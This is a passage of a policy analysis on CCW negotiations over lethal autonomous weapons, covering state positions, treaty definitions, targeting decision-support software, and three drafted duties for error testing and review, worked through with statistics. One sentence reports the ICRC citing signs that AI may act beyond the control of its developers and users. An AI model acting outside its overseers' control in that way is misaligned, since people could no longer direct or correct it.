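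Both sides had asked for more than the group agreed to. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, 日本時事新聞 reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The group will instead meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) in The News International. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

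A binding protocol is therefore years away even if everything goes well. Under the CCW, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on explosive remnants of war took effect three years after it was adopted. At that pace, a text adopted in late 2028 would take effect in late 2031.

### What the governments want, and why

The United States prefers a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The need for revision is a good reason to keep test methods out of a treaty, since they will quickly become outdated, but a weaker reason to leave out the duty to test.

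Russia argues that IHL already applies in full and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Outsiders could then rarely show that a state had chosen wrongly. Turkey also opposes treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and rejects any reading that would require constant direct human control.

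The larger European powers hold positions between those of these governments and the treaty's supporters. In 2022 Germany, France and five other European states proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. In September 2026 France stressed that the group's text was not a treaty, but thought it contained the core of what states needed and could be refined later. Britain values the CCW because it brings legal, military and technical experts together. It asked for a mandate with broad support but did not ask for a protocol.

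Austria warned that without common rules a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine IHL, and predicted that another round of discussion would settle none of the open questions. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on immediate negotiations. It repeated its call for bans, citing signs that AI may act beyond the control of its developers and users. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general had said in a joint appeal in August that the review conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules.

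Supporters of a treaty are in the majority. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published a count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist notes that it includes states that are merely open to negotiating a treaty. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

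Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, whereas the General Assembly can decide by majority. Some observers therefore want a separate process, like the ones that produced the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. This would probably produce a stricter treaty sooner, but probably without the most important military powers. Japan's government raised that objection in 2024, when it asked for effective rules rather than binding ones and stressed the need to include states with advanced technology.

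### Software that only recommends

Even an ambitious CCW protocol might not help the officer who reviews a list of names. The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This definition excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. Officers using a system like Lavender formally make both decisions, so the definition may not cover it.

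The chair recorded the group's understanding that the boundary depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. The exclusion can apply if personnel have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but not if they specify only a class of targets and the system picks the individuals. The chair didn't say how much thought a person must put into choosing. If a 20-second approval is enough, an army can move a system outside the rules by adding an officer who approves everything.

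Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the text could also be surprisingly broad. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", might cover any sensor or analytical program that can feed a network containing an autonomous weapon, and such programs might then need review under Article 36. The chair considered the two phrases equivalent.

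If Sari is right, the text would not cover the commander's software while officers approve its nominations. It might cover the software once the army connects it to drones that attack by themselves, even though the software would make the same mistakes about long tools at dusk.

Other international processes do cover decision support, but none of them is binding:

- The UN General Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on AI in the military domain as a whole. The first, adopted in December 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and informal exchanges in Geneva followed in 2026.
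- The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, take the same broad view. The blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace what military AI produces. At the 2026 summit in Spain only about a third of the governments attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.
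- The American-led declaration of 2023 covers military AI in general, including decision support.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty, but it excludes national defence. For now, only existing international humanitarian law and each state's own rules govern targeting software that leaves the decision to a person.

### Three ways to write the duty

Whichever route a state takes, it could start with an absolute rule. Nobody could attack a target that a system has nominated unless the state has assessed the system for use in that place and a person has seen the reasons for the nomination and approved the attack. This rule would be clear, and an inspector could easily check for a signature, but it would need an exception for a warship's automatic missile defences.

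In the town example, an army could obey this rule and achieve little. The hurried officer would approve each strike after glancing at a standard phrase such as "behaviour consistent with membership", and about 45% of the list would still be wrong. The army could also deny that its software nominates anyone, much as the IDF calls Lavender a database. The drafters should therefore cover any software whose output an army uses to choose whom or what to attack.

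A second version would require the same measures "where feasible". The ship's crew could then defend itself. In the town, feasibility would depend on staffing. Three officers working twelve-hour shifts would need 26 days to spend half an hour on each of the 1,890 names. The commander could plausibly call that infeasible and go back to having officers glance at each name. But if she raises the threshold, the list shrinks to 699 names, which the same officers can review in just under ten days. The test therefore has to be whether any feasible combination of measures would protect civilians better, not only whether she can carry out one of them in full.

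If the duties applied only where feasible, an army could evade them long before an operation by training too few reviewers, or by buying software that produces no explanations and then claiming that explanations are unavailable. To prevent this, the rule could apply from procurement onwards and require commanders to record which measures they rejected and why. If commanders reported a shortage of reviewers for three months, the ministry could hardly claim that it did not know about it.

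Under the third version, a person must review every nomination if tests show that more than 5% of a system's nominations are wrong. If more than 5% are still wrong after review, the army must stop using the system. In the town, the system fails this test when set to the lower threshold, since 20% of the list is still wrong even after the careful officer reviews it. With the higher threshold, his review leaves 4% wrong and the system passes. Only this version forces the commander to change the threshold.

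The rule works badly when the share of wrong nominations is below the limit, though. In the town with 10,000 fighters, only 1.5% of the nominations at the higher threshold are wrong, so the rule wouldn't require review. Yet the list would contain 90 protected people, and the careful officer could have removed about 72 of them.

An army can evade an error limit most simply by not measuring errors. If the duty begins only when "tests show" a high rate, an army that runs no tests never triggers it. An army that does test can lower its measured rate by testing where fighters are plentiful, or by counting anyone loosely connected to an armed group as a correct answer.

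Small samples also make it easier for an inaccurate system to pass. Suppose the army checks 20 nominations and passes the system if it finds at most one error, or 5%. At the higher threshold, where 14% of nominations are wrong, the system has a 21% chance of passing. If the army draws three such samples and reports only the best, that chance rises to about 50%.

The drafters can close most of these gaps by treating an untested system as one that exceeds the error limit. The army would then have to prove that the error rate is low, using a sample of nominations from the area where it is fighting. It would have to register the sample before anyone sees the results. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of nominations are wrong, it would need a sample of about 60 with no errors. A system that is wrong 14% of the time would pass that test about once in 8,500 attempts, but one that is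 wrong 1% of the time would still fail it 45% of the time. An army with good software should therefore choose a larger sample, which would allow for a few errors.

Combining the second and third versions would work better than using either alone. The army would take every feasible measure whatever the error rate, and would suspend the system if the rate after review was too high or unknown. Someone outside the chain of command would still have to see the test results. Turkey's objection to sharing proprietary technology need not prevent this, because disclosing only the error rate and the place and date of the test would not reveal any of that technology.
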